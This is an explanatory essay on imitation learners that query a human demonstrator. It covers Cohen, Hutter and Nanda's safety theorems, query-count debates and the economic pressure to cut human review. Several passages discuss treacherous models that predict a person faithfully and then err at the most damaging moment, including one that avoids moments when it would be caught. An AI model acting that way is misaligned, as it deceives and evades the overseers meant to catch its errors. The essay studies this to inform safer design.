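# Economic pressure to make an AI imitator ask its human demonstrator less, or not at all

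## How does an imitator that asks its human demonstrator work?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns to act by observing a person, the demonstrator. For example, a driving program can learn from recordings of human drivers. Usually, developers collect examples, train the program on them, and then deploy it, after which the demonstrator has nothing more to do.

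That arrangement has a weak point, because an imitator's actions affect what it faces next. One odd action can put it in a situation the demonstrator was never in, where the old examples help little and its next action is likely to be even odder. Some designs therefore keep the demonstrator available. When the imitator can't determine what the person would do, it makes a query, and the person chooses the action. Queries make the imitator safer, but someone has to be there to answer them, and a competing system that never asks avoids that cost. Whether a firm would keep paying for the person depends first on what the design needs the person for.

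*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the fullest theory of such a system. Earlier formal work assumed that the environment restarts, which is like giving a driving program a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption. Their example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation covers everything clients might want. Their imitator starts knowing nothing about the demonstrator and gets one run.

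Safety researchers are drawn to copying a person because a program that maximises a score may do so in ways nobody intended, while a good copy of a careful person should be about as careful as that person. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six published arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans would pose a risk of human extinction.

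### One step of the imitator

The imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model assigns a probability to every available action, given everything that has happened so far. The list may be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each model π has a prior weight w(π), the probability the imitator gives it before seeing any data, and the weights add up to 1. For example, the list could contain every program that runs within a certain time limit, with shorter programs given more weight. The correct model of the demonstrator is π^d, and its prior weight is w(π^d).

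Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates its models' weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to the action, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. The weights don't change when the imitator acts, because its own choice provides no information about the demonstrator.

Next the imitator ranks the models by weight. Its top set contains each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the imitator is. A smaller α lets more models into the set, which never holds more than 1/α models.

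For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and acts with that probability. If the top models disagree, these lowest values add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability of a query:

θ_q = 1 − (sum over all actions of the lowest probability any top model gives)

For example, suppose the demonstrator is a clerk who approves or refuses refund requests, and the imitator has just two models of the clerk.

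| | Weight | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lowest value | | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With α = 0.1, both models are in the top set. The lowest values add up to 0.7, so θ_q is 0.3. The imitator approves the refund with probability 0.6, refuses it with probability 0.1, and passes it to the clerk with probability 0.3.

Suppose the clerk gets the request and approves it. Model A's weight becomes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and Model B's becomes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which rescale to 0.78 and 0.22. If the clerk also approves the next three queried requests, Model B's weight falls below 0.08 and Model B leaves the top set. With only Model A left, there is no disagreement, so θ_q drops to 0. In this tiny example the change is permanent, because the weights change only when the imitator queries, and it won't query again. That is fine if Model A is right, but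 a clerk who really behaved like Model B would approve four requests in a row about 13% of the time, and the imitator would then be permanently wrong.

Because the imitator uses the minimum probability across the models in the top set, it can't take an action on its own if any of them gives that action zero probability. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the work, presents this as the main advantage. The post addresses the risk of a false model that predicts the demonstrator well for a long time and then errs when the error does damage. As long as the correct model is also in the top set, the false model can't raise the probability of any action above what the correct model gives it, and can only cause a query.

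### What Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove

All of this depends on one assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call realizability, that the correct model of the demonstrator is on the imitator's list. They concede that meeting this assumption is infeasible in many settings, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person somewhere. They think it plausible that a close approximation on the list would do nearly as well, but they don't prove it.

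Their Theorem 2 concerns the accident that befell the refund imitator, in which the correct model drops out of the top set. The probability that it never drops out, at any step, satisfies

P(π^d is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w(π^d)

If the correct model starts with a weight of one in a million and α is one in a billion, the chance of ever losing that model is at most one in a thousand. The proof tracks the inverse of the correct model's weight. On average this inverse never rises, however long the process runs, so it rarely climbs from 1/w(π^d) to 1/α. For a clerk who matches Model B, with a prior weight of 0.3 and α at 0.1, the theorem guarantees only a two-thirds chance of keeping the right model. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w(π^d). However, they offer no general method for estimating w(π^d), which the operator doesn't know.

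Theorem 1 is the result that makes the design look affordable. It bounds the expected sum, over all time, of the cubes of the query probability:

E[ Σ θ_q³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w(π^d) + 12)

Here |A| is the number of available actions. The right-hand side can be very large, but it is finite, so θ_q can't keep returning to 1%, or to any other fixed positive level, forever. Queries therefore become rare, but they could continue forever without violating the theorem. For example, if the query probability at step t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all time, while the expected number of queries would reach about 2,000 in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million.

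Theorem 5 is the main safety result. While the correct model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for any action is no higher than the demonstrator's. Queries add a bit more, because the demonstrator might choose that action when asked. The total is at most (1 + θ_q) times the demonstrator's probability. If the refund clerk really is Model A, for example, a refusal has probability 0.1 from the imitator acting alone plus 0.3 × 0.1 from queries. The total of 0.13 is exactly 1.3 times the 0.1 it would be if the clerk handled everything. Over a long run these factors multiply, but because θ_q shrinks, Cohen and colleagues can limit how far the product grows.

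Take, then, any bad event B that could happen within the first t steps. Holding t fixed,

as P(B if the demonstrator acts throughout) → 0, P(B under the imitator, with π^d always in the top set) → 0

Adding α/w(π^d), the failure probability from Theorem 2, covers the runs in which the correct model is dropped. The imitator is unlikely to cause anything that the demonstrator would almost never cause. Nobody has to list the bad events beforehand or limit how bad they could be.

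The limit is much more reassuring than the rate at which the ceiling approaches it. The ceiling falls only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity, so squaring the probability of an already extremely rare event cuts the ceiling about eightfold. The ceiling also rises as the run gets longer. The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts differently to an action because of who chose it. A client who would leave on learning that a program wrote an email breaks that condition, even if the email is word for word what the human would have sent.

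### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the design with a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator looks after three fussy clients. When a client wants a restaurant for the night, the demonstrator tells the restaurant team, yes or no, whether the place should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. There are 16 possible messages, and the demonstrator can also do nothing when no client has asked, which makes 17 possible actions.

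She works by intuition and varies her answers from night to night. For each client and each of the four features, the probability that she says yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model of her is therefore a list of 12 numbers, each with three possible values, so there are 3¹² (about 531,000) models. A client notices a bad imitation and quits once the recommendations so far fit some other set of tastes more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always insists on a Michelin star quits the first time the agency leaves it out.

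The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times, for 32,768 steps each. The imitator made 487 queries per run on average, give or take about 53, and no client quit.

That is a query rate of 1.5% per step. This somewhat understates how often the imitator asks when there is a decision to make, because only about 3 steps in 8 carry a client request. On the other steps every model does nothing, so the models don't disagree and the imitator has nothing to ask about. The demonstrator decided about 4% of the roughly 12,300 requests in a run, so the imitator still saves her a lot of time.

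A snapshot from step 1,000 of one run illustrates how cautious the imitator is with such a small α. For one message about the second client, the model with the most weight gave a probability of 0.22, while another model, with roughly four million times less weight, gave 0.11. The second model was still in the top set, so the imitator used 0.11 and added the difference to the query probability. If all the models began with equal weight, Theorem 2 puts the chance of ever losing the correct one at about one in 190 million.

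The example is limited evidence about real deployments. The correct model is on the list by construction, the clients' tastes never change, and half a million models is a tiny list compared with what imitating a whole person might require. There is also no practical way yet to run the design at scale. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose using the same imitator to restrain a reward-seeking AI system, but they describe it as intractable and say that how to approximate it is still an open question. They mention running an ensemble of models in place of the top set. Where catastrophe is possible, however, they hesitate to recommend this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every possibility that matters.

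### The dial and the person on call

An operator who finds the queries too frequent can loosen the threshold by raising α. A higher α makes it harder for a model to enter the top set, so fewer models remain to disagree and the imitator asks less. In the refund case, Model B would leave the top set after a single approval at α = 0.25. At α = 0.4 it would never get in, and the imitator would never ask the clerk anything. In other designs, such as the driving system that Zhang and Cho built in 2017, the imitator asks when a separate program predicts that the imitator's error will exceed a set level. An operator loosens that threshold by raising the level.

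Raising alpha has no immediate drawback, but it weakens the guarantee of Theorem 2. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen considers how a false model that has been accurate so far could still cause an error, and one of the few remaining ways is if "the operators quietly increase alpha after the billionth query". He also says there that he thinks about what percentage of steps an operator would tolerate as queries in the long run, rather than the total number of queries.

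The probability that the imitator asks its demonstrator can fall towards zero while the need for a person remains. Cohen and colleagues call this the design's obvious downside, because "the training never ends". The 2024 paper also acknowledges that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback, but presents the falling query probability as encouraging. A later design in the same line of work, the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), has the same feature. Like the imitator, it cannot be computed exactly. It maximises reward but hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted reward drops too low, and also at random moments so that it can learn. The chance of a random handover at step t is 1 divided by the cube root of t, which falls to 1% by the millionth step but never reaches zero. Ebtekar and Cohen write that the mentors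 can be trusted AI policies or human operators available "as needed".

Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator will ask over its whole life, but not when it will ask for the last time, and no one at the travel agency could recognise the last query when it came. The agency would therefore have to keep its client expert, or somebody whose choices match hers, available for as long as the imitator runs. It would be paying for her availability even on the 24 requests out of 25 that she never sees, an expense that a competitor whose system never asks would avoid.

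## How many questions does the guarantee require?

The operator pays for the demonstrator's time only during training if the imitator stops asking questions once it has learned the job. Otherwise, the operator keeps paying for as long as the system runs. The proven limits on the number of questions are fairly reassuring for small, well-defined tasks, but nobody has proved a usable limit for a task as open-ended as imitating a whole person.

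### The travel agency's bill

Theorem 1 is the natural place to look for a number. For the travel agency, with its 17 actions and 531,441 equally weighted models, the ceiling that Cohen and colleagues put on the sum of cubed query probabilities, |A|·α⁻³·(24/w(π^d) + 12), comes to

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁵⁰

In the simulation, the imitator made an average of 487 queries per run. A probability is never smaller than its cube, so the cubes of the query probabilities added up to at most 487 per run, on average. The guarantee's ceiling on that sum is more than 10⁴⁷ times higher. An imitator could take one step a second and query at every step for over 10³² times the age of the universe without exceeding it.

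Even a low ceiling on the sum of cubed query probabilities would not limit the total number of queries, because cubing shrinks small probabilities so much. A million steps, each with a 1% chance of a query, add only 1 to the sum but produce about 10,000 queries. For the same reason, queries at a rate of 1/√t can go on forever while the sum stays finite.

The theorem limits the query rate. If S is the ceiling, then by Hölder's inequality the expected number of queries in the first T steps is at most S^(1/3) · T^(2/3). That total can grow without end, but as a share of all steps it is at most (S/T)^(1/3), which halves each time the run becomes eight times longer. At the travel agency, this limit falls below 100% of steps only after step 2.2 × 10⁵⁰.

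The ceiling also rises steeply as the list of models grows. Because α has to be smaller than w(π^d), the ceiling grows with the fourth power of 1/w(π^d). Doubling a list of equally weighted models therefore multiplies it by 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better proof would remove it.

A rough calculation suggests that the 487 questions asked at the travel agency have little to do with fourth powers. The slowest thing to learn about a client is whether the demonstrator says yes to some feature with probability 1/3 or 2/3. Each answer shifts the odds by a factor of two, towards the right value two times in three and towards the wrong one otherwise, so on average it takes three answers to double the odds in favour of the right value. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the wrong value leaves the top set only when it is about 10¹⁴ times less likely than the right one, which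 takes about 47 doublings, or 140 answers. That makes 420 answers for three clients, and unlucky streaks could plausibly account for the rest.

By the same arithmetic, making α a thousand times smaller would add only about 30 answers per client, although it would raise Theorem 1's upper bound a billionfold. Nearly all the queries should come in the first quarter of the run, because the imitator passes at least a third of a client's requests to the demonstrator while the top models still disagree about that client. The travel agency would therefore pay for most of the answers early, as a training expense.

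### A thousand models and one trap

At the travel agency, a model that is wrong about a client's tastes makes slightly wrong predictions on every request from that client, so every answer provides some evidence against it. In February 2021, in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case where wrong models are very hard to detect.

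Suppose the imitator has 1,000 equally weighted models and faces 1,000 decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, all 999 wrong models predict the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single wrong model differs from the correct model and the other 998 wrong ones. The imitator therefore sees a 999-to-1 split every time and can't tell whether the model that differs is wrong or is the only correct one, so it is safe only if it asks every time. With N such models it needs about N queries, so the count grows as 1/w(π^d), where w(π^d) is the correct model's prior weight. Christiano thought that the correct model of a human probably had a prior weight below 2^(−10¹⁴), which is the weight of a model 100 trillion bits long if each bit halves its weight.

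Cohen agreed with the count and added that the bound he had proved was worse, but he called the case "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. He gave the example of an imitator whose first observation is the paragraph he was typing. At least half of the models that started with more weight than the correct one would have predicted some other text, so the observation would eliminate them. As long as each new observation eliminates at least half of those that remain, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w(π^d).

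Cohen wasn't sure this phase would ever end. If it did, the surviving models would all be able to predict the person, but the wrong ones would be treacherous, predicting correctly until a good moment to err. The correct model's weight by then would be roughly its prior weight divided by the treacherous models' prior weight, a far less extreme number than 2^(−10¹⁴).

Taking the logarithm still leaves a very large number, because the base-2 logarithm of 2^(10¹⁴) is 10¹⁴. At one yes-or-no answer per second, that many answers would take about three million years. Richer answers, such as whole paragraphs of text, would shorten this enormously, and so would demonstrations collected in advance. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a block of consecutive queries and treating the resulting weights as the new prior. If half the models confidently predict one action and half another, a single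 answer nearly doubles the correct model's weight. But in Christiano's problem, one wrong model errs at step 1, another at step 2 and so on, so each demonstration eliminates just one of them.

A theorem in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) shows how much depends on what each answer reveals. It concerns a system that tries to identify a program by asking for the program's output on inputs of the system's choosing. If the program has prior weight p and every answer carries at least γ bits of information, the number of queries is at most

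⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

The guarantee requires 19 queries for a program with a prior weight of one in a million if each answer is worth a full bit. At the start of Christiano's case, the usual answer eliminates one model in a thousand and is worth about 0.0014 bits, so the factor 1/γ is about 700. An imitator is also at a disadvantage compared with this system because it can't choose the most informative situations.

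### Kosoy's sketch and the 100 bits

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied to Christiano with an algorithm that separates the two phases. Let δ be a known lower bound on the prior weight of the correct model, and let ε be a known upper bound on the combined prior weight of all malign models, meaning models that predict well until an error would do the most damage. For simplicity, Kosoy allows only two actions and assumes that each model predicts one of them with certainty.

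The learner discards every model that weighs less than δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weight behind each action, counting only models that have never been wrong. If one action leads by more than ε, the learner takes that action, because all the malign models together couldn't have produced that lead. It also acts if the surviving models all agree, and otherwise it queries the demonstrator.

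While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are nearly level, so each answer removes about half the weight. This can happen about log(1/ε) times. After that, the survivors weigh about ε in total and at least δ each, so there are at most about ε/δ of them, and each query removes at least one. The total is roughly

log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 1/1,000 and δ is 1/1,000,000, the learner needs about 10 + 1,000 queries. In Christiano's case, nearly all the weight is malign, so ε is close to 1. With δ at 1/1,000, the formula gives 1,000 queries, which matches his figure.

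Christiano agreed that this answered the question for people who always act the same way in the same situation. For people whose choices vary, he expected something like ε²/δ², because a malign model could do damage through small shifts in probability. Cohen was less confident that the result would extend easily to this case, because probabilities can shrink to zero and still have an infinite sum, as with 1/√t.

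The larger worry was the ratio ε/δ itself. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean about 10³⁰ queries. If models are a trillion bits long, he argued, it wouldn't be surprising if a treacherous one were 100 bits shorter than the honest one. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ ways to pad the shorter model with 100 useless bits, and each padded version would have the same weight as the honest model.

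Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter than the treacherous one. A treacherous model has to predict what the person would do and also determine when to deviate, so it should contain an honest model as a part. Christiano answered that a part can be longer than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. A program that produces a model of a human could therefore be shorter than the model itself.

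Cohen also expected treacherous models to favour the same few important moments, so that one query would expose many of these models. Christiano replied that a competent treacherous model would avoid moments when it was likely to be caught.

Christiano's point about programs that generate programs is correct, and it refutes the claim that the honest model must be shorter. It doesn't show that the honest model is longer, let alone by 100 bits. Nobody has measured ε/δ for any realistic set of models. Cohen agreed that the early, logarithmic phase deserved its own theorem, but he suspected that the mathematics could only include it as an extra assumption.

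### When similar situations call for similar actions

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior weights. At each step, the learner sees a situation described by a list of n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor (the paper's term for the demonstrator). Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the learner's overall chance of survival. The learner never observes the probabilities. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

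Instead of a prior, they assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the loss in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. A later paper by the group gives the example of two spots on an X-ray, of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the description has to place the two spots far apart.

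This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner's query rate falls to zero as runs get longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof places every situation on a line from 0 to 1, cuts the line into equal sections and tosses a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is safe there. The mentor knows the results. A query in one section provides no information about any other, so the learner has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. A wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but the risks accumulate. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a learner that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It gets about half of them wrong, which makes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk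 of 1 in 40,000, so the learner's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The result doesn't contradict Theorem 1. With 10,000 coin tosses there are 2^10,000 possible mentors, so if all are equally likely, the correct model has a prior weight of 2^(−10,000). Longer runs in the proof have more sections, which lowers the weight further. Even the base-2 logarithm of 1/w(π^d) is 10,000, which is one query for each section. If a person's behaviour contains 10,000 facts that can't be inferred from one another, any imitator has to ask about nearly all of them.

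People are usually more regular than coin tosses, and the positive result depends on this. Suppose the refund clerk approves every request below a certain amount and refuses the rest. If the clerk approves a $50 refund, they would also approve a $20 one, so a single answer settles many other cases. Statisticians measure the flexibility of a class of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers. Cut-off rules like the clerk's have a VC dimension of 1.

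Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both go to zero as the run gets longer, if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can pick the situations freely, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. The algorithm mostly follows rules that have matched the mentor so far. It asks the mentor at random times, and also when the situation is too far from those in which the mentor has already demonstrated the action the algorithm is about to take.

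In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to a learner that must also earn reward, in a world where some moves can't be undone and nobody resets the learner after a mistake. They prove that an algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, if similar situations also lead to similar outcomes. They also lower the growth in queries over T steps from T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

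Both powers of T are close to T unless n is small. Even in familiar situations, the 2025 algorithm queries at random with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)), which works out as follows.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Chance of a random query at each step of a million-step run | Length of run at which the chance falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

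The imitator asks questions in unfamiliar situations in addition to its random queries. The total never levels off. With n = 1, random queries alone number about 32,000 in a run of a million steps and a million in a run of a hundred million steps.

Plaut and colleagues describe the growth as "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to learn everything from queries, and covering a high-dimensional space takes an enormous number of them. Like Cohen and colleagues, they expect data collected beforehand to help a lot. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which is a major unsolved problem.

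*Ask to Learn* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its learner stops asking a human collaborator questions after finitely many queries. The guarantee covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and a finite set of possible situations. The travel agency's work is closer to this than that of the sales representative, whose clients might write anything.

A learner can also avoid asking questions entirely if doing nothing is always safe. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor, partly because providing one for every deployed system may be impractical. Their learner follows an existing policy only in situations close to those where the policy is known to work, and otherwise abstains. But it learns nothing by abstaining. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can make its average regret per step approach zero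 in the worst case. A driving program on a motorway has no safe way to do nothing, so it would still need the mentor.

### What an operator can forecast

The number of queries is partly predictable. If the task consists of separate tastes or rules that don't change, a pilot run shows how many answers the imitator needs for each one. A fourth client at the travel agency, for example, would add about 160 queries. The designer sets the schedule for random queries in advance. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent makes about 15,000 of them in the first million steps and 8,800 in the second. The operator can also expect queries to become rarer in the long run if the correct model is on the list and stays in the top set.

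These results don't give the operator a maximum number of hours to budget for. The proven upper bounds depend on w(π^d) or on ε/δ, and no one knows how to estimate either for a real person. A pilot run won't reveal either value, because a wrong model could match the demonstrator perfectly for two years and make its first error in the third.

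## What does asking cost against a rival that never asks?

An operator who can't forecast how many queries an imitator will make can still work out what each one costs. The relevant comparison is with an autonomous rival, a system that does the same work and never waits for a human. The rival can be many times cheaper even when queries are rare, and falling AI prices widen the gap in relative cost. Whether this drives the imitator out of the market depends mostly on what errors cost and who pays for them.

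### The price of a decision

Let t_m and c_m be the time and money the machine needs for one decision, and t_h and c_h the time and money that a query adds. The machine works on every decision and the demonstrator on a share θ_q of them, so on average

time per decision = t_m + θ_q · t_h

cost per decision = c_m + θ_q · c_h

Suppose the machine takes 1 second and costs $0.001 per decision, while the demonstrator takes 2 minutes and costs $2, a rate of $60 an hour.

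| Query rate | Time per decision | Cost per decision | Human's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.8 seconds | 8.1 cents | 99% |
| 1% | 2.2 seconds | 2.1 cents | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.12 seconds | 0.3 cents | 67% |
| Autonomous rival | 1 second | 0.1 cents | 0% |

The travel agency's imitator passed on roughly 4% of client requests to a human. At that rate, a decision costs 81 times as much as the rival's, but only about a twenty-fifth as much as one made by a person. An agency that competes only with human agencies could easily afford the queries, so the pressure to reduce them starts when an autonomous rival enters the market.

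To stay within 10% of the rival's speed, the imitator has to ask less than once in 1,200 decisions. To stay within 10% of the rival's cost, the limit is once in 20,000. A faster machine would have to ask less often to meet the speed target, because a two-minute wait is longer relative to the machine's own work. If the machine took only a tenth of a second per decision, the limit would be once in 12,000.

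These formulas charge for the demonstrator only while she answers, so they leave out the cost of keeping her available between queries.

### Waits in a chain

The averages don't show how unevenly the delay is spread. At a 1% query rate, 99 decisions in 100 take one second and the other takes just over two minutes. If the decisions are separate refund requests, only the customer whose request goes to the clerk notices the wait.

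In many tasks, though, each step depends on the one before. A program that plans a trip can't book a restaurant until it has determined which city the client will be in that night. If it queries at step 12, step 13 and every later step are delayed until the answer arrives. The chance that a chain of n steps finishes without a single wait is (1 − θ_q)ⁿ. At a 1% query rate, this is 37% for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. The 1,000-step chain takes 37 minutes on average, compared with 17 minutes for the rival.

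Longer chains can also cancel the benefit of rarer queries. A 1,000-step chain at a query rate of 0.1% is about as likely to stall as a 100-step chain at 1%.

An operator can keep the machines busy by running many chains at once, but each client still waits for their own chain. The wait is also much longer than two minutes if the demonstrator is away. If a query comes at 6 p.m. and the demonstrator answers at 9 a.m., the chain stops for 15 hours, in which the rival could take 54,000 steps.

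*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that people can't approve every action once AI agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people decide at selected points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. The imitator also stops only at selected points, but it selects them by how much its models disagree. It might therefore stop to ask whether a restaurant should look good on Instagram, and the wait would be as long as for a question about a large payment.

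### When the machine gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

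The cost of the demonstrator's time does not fall like the machine's. Suppose the machine's cost falls 13-fold a year, while the query rate stays at 1% and each query still costs $2 of her time.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous rival | $1.00 | $0.077 | $0.006 |
| Imitator | $21.00 | $20.08 | $20.01 |
| Human's share of the imitator's cost | 95.2% | 99.6% | 99.97% |
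| Imitator's cost relative to the rival's | 21 times | 261 times | 3,381 times |

To hold the ratio at 21, the query rate would also have to fall 13-fold a year, from 1% to 0.08% and then to 0.006%. An imitator with a small, fixed task might manage this, since the one at the travel agency probably made nearly all its queries in the first quarter of its run. It would be harder for a design whose query rate falls more slowly. In Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, the rate of random handovers is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of steps, so a 13-fold fall takes about 2,200 times as many steps.

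The estimate is only a rough guide to what a business pays. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs. They also find that the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article, says that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall could reflect a subsidy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even the slowest of these, a 3.23-fold annual fall, would raise the ratio from 21 to about 210 in two years.

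The ratio may overstate the imitator's disadvantage, because the gap in dollars doesn't grow. A cheaper machine lowers both systems' costs by the same amount, so at a 1% query rate the imitator always costs $20 more per 1,000 decisions. That is two cents per decision, which hardly matters if the agency earns $5 on each restaurant booking.

The two cents start to matter if competition pushes the price of a booking down towards the rival's cost. Cheaper machines also encourage firms to automate many more decisions. A firm that makes a million decisions a day and asks a human about 1% of them needs about 42 people working eight-hour shifts to answer. If decisions become 13 times cheaper and the firm therefore makes 13 million a day, it needs about 540 people.

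### Work with and without review

No full-scale imitator exists to time against a rival, but researchers have compared AI work with and without human review. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used 220 tasks that professionals from 44 occupations based on their own work. On average, an expert took 404 minutes to complete a task, which cost $361. Reviewing an AI model's version took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

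The OpenAI researchers compared two ways of using a model. In one, nobody checks the result. In the other, an expert reviews it and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected cost of the reviewed version is

model's cost + review cost + (1 − w) × expert's cost

where w is the model's win rate, the share of tasks on which graders preferred its work to a human expert's. It was 39% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o.

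| Compared with an unaided expert | Speed | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no review | 90 times faster | 474 times cheaper |
| GPT-5, review and redo | 1.12 times faster | 1.18 times cheaper |
| GPT-4o, no review | 327 times faster | 5,172 times cheaper |
| GPT-4o, review and redo | slower (0.87 times the speed) | dearer (0.90 times cheaper) |

The weaker model looks like the better bargain until review is included, and then it costs more than having no model at all. A firm that compares only running costs would therefore choose the system whose work most often needs redoing.

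Better models raise w, but they can't remove the cost of the review. If GPT-5 had won every time, the reviewed version would still have been only about four times cheaper than the expert, because someone would still have spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main attraction of AI agents, their ability to work on their own.

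An imitator has an advantage here, since its demonstrator sees only the cases the imitator passes on. With GPT-5's figures in the model above, a system that handed 1% of tasks to the expert to do in full would average about $4.40 and 8.5 minutes per task. That cost is less than one-eightieth of the expert's but nearly six times that of never asking. The system could hand over at most one task in 900 to stay within 10% of the rival's time, or one in 4,700 to stay within 10% of its cost. Compared with the illustrative limits, the one for time is similar and the one for cost is somewhat looser. But nobody has shown that a system could choose the right 1% of these tasks.

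An operator can reduce the human's workload without accepting more errors by improving the system's judgement of when it is likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a framework for measuring the reliability, human effort and running cost of an AI system together with its reviewers. In one result from this work, reported in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the accuracy of two systems on their own differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, so the first system's operator would pay for about a third more review.

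Review doesn't guarantee correct work. In GDPval, expert graders agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by checking only its finished work, so they need to supervise it while it runs. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Shao and colleagues found that people and agents did better together, but communication problems added steps when the users were simulated.

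### Why a firm might stop checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of competition on the difference between machine costs and human costs. They give every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

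A programmer finds out in milliseconds that code won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because someone remains responsible for the result until it ends. Experience lowers the cost, since experts can often foresee how things will turn out. But an expert who is twice as experienced and charges three times as much makes verification 50% more expensive.

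The costs of automation and verification divide all tasks into four zones. A task is cheap to automate if the machine costs less than a human worker, and affordable to verify if the firm's verification budget covers the checking.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

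Cheaper computing moves tasks from the bottom row to the top, but not from right to left, which takes more experienced people, faster feedback or a bigger budget. So more and more tasks end up where a machine can do the work cheaply but nobody can afford to check it.

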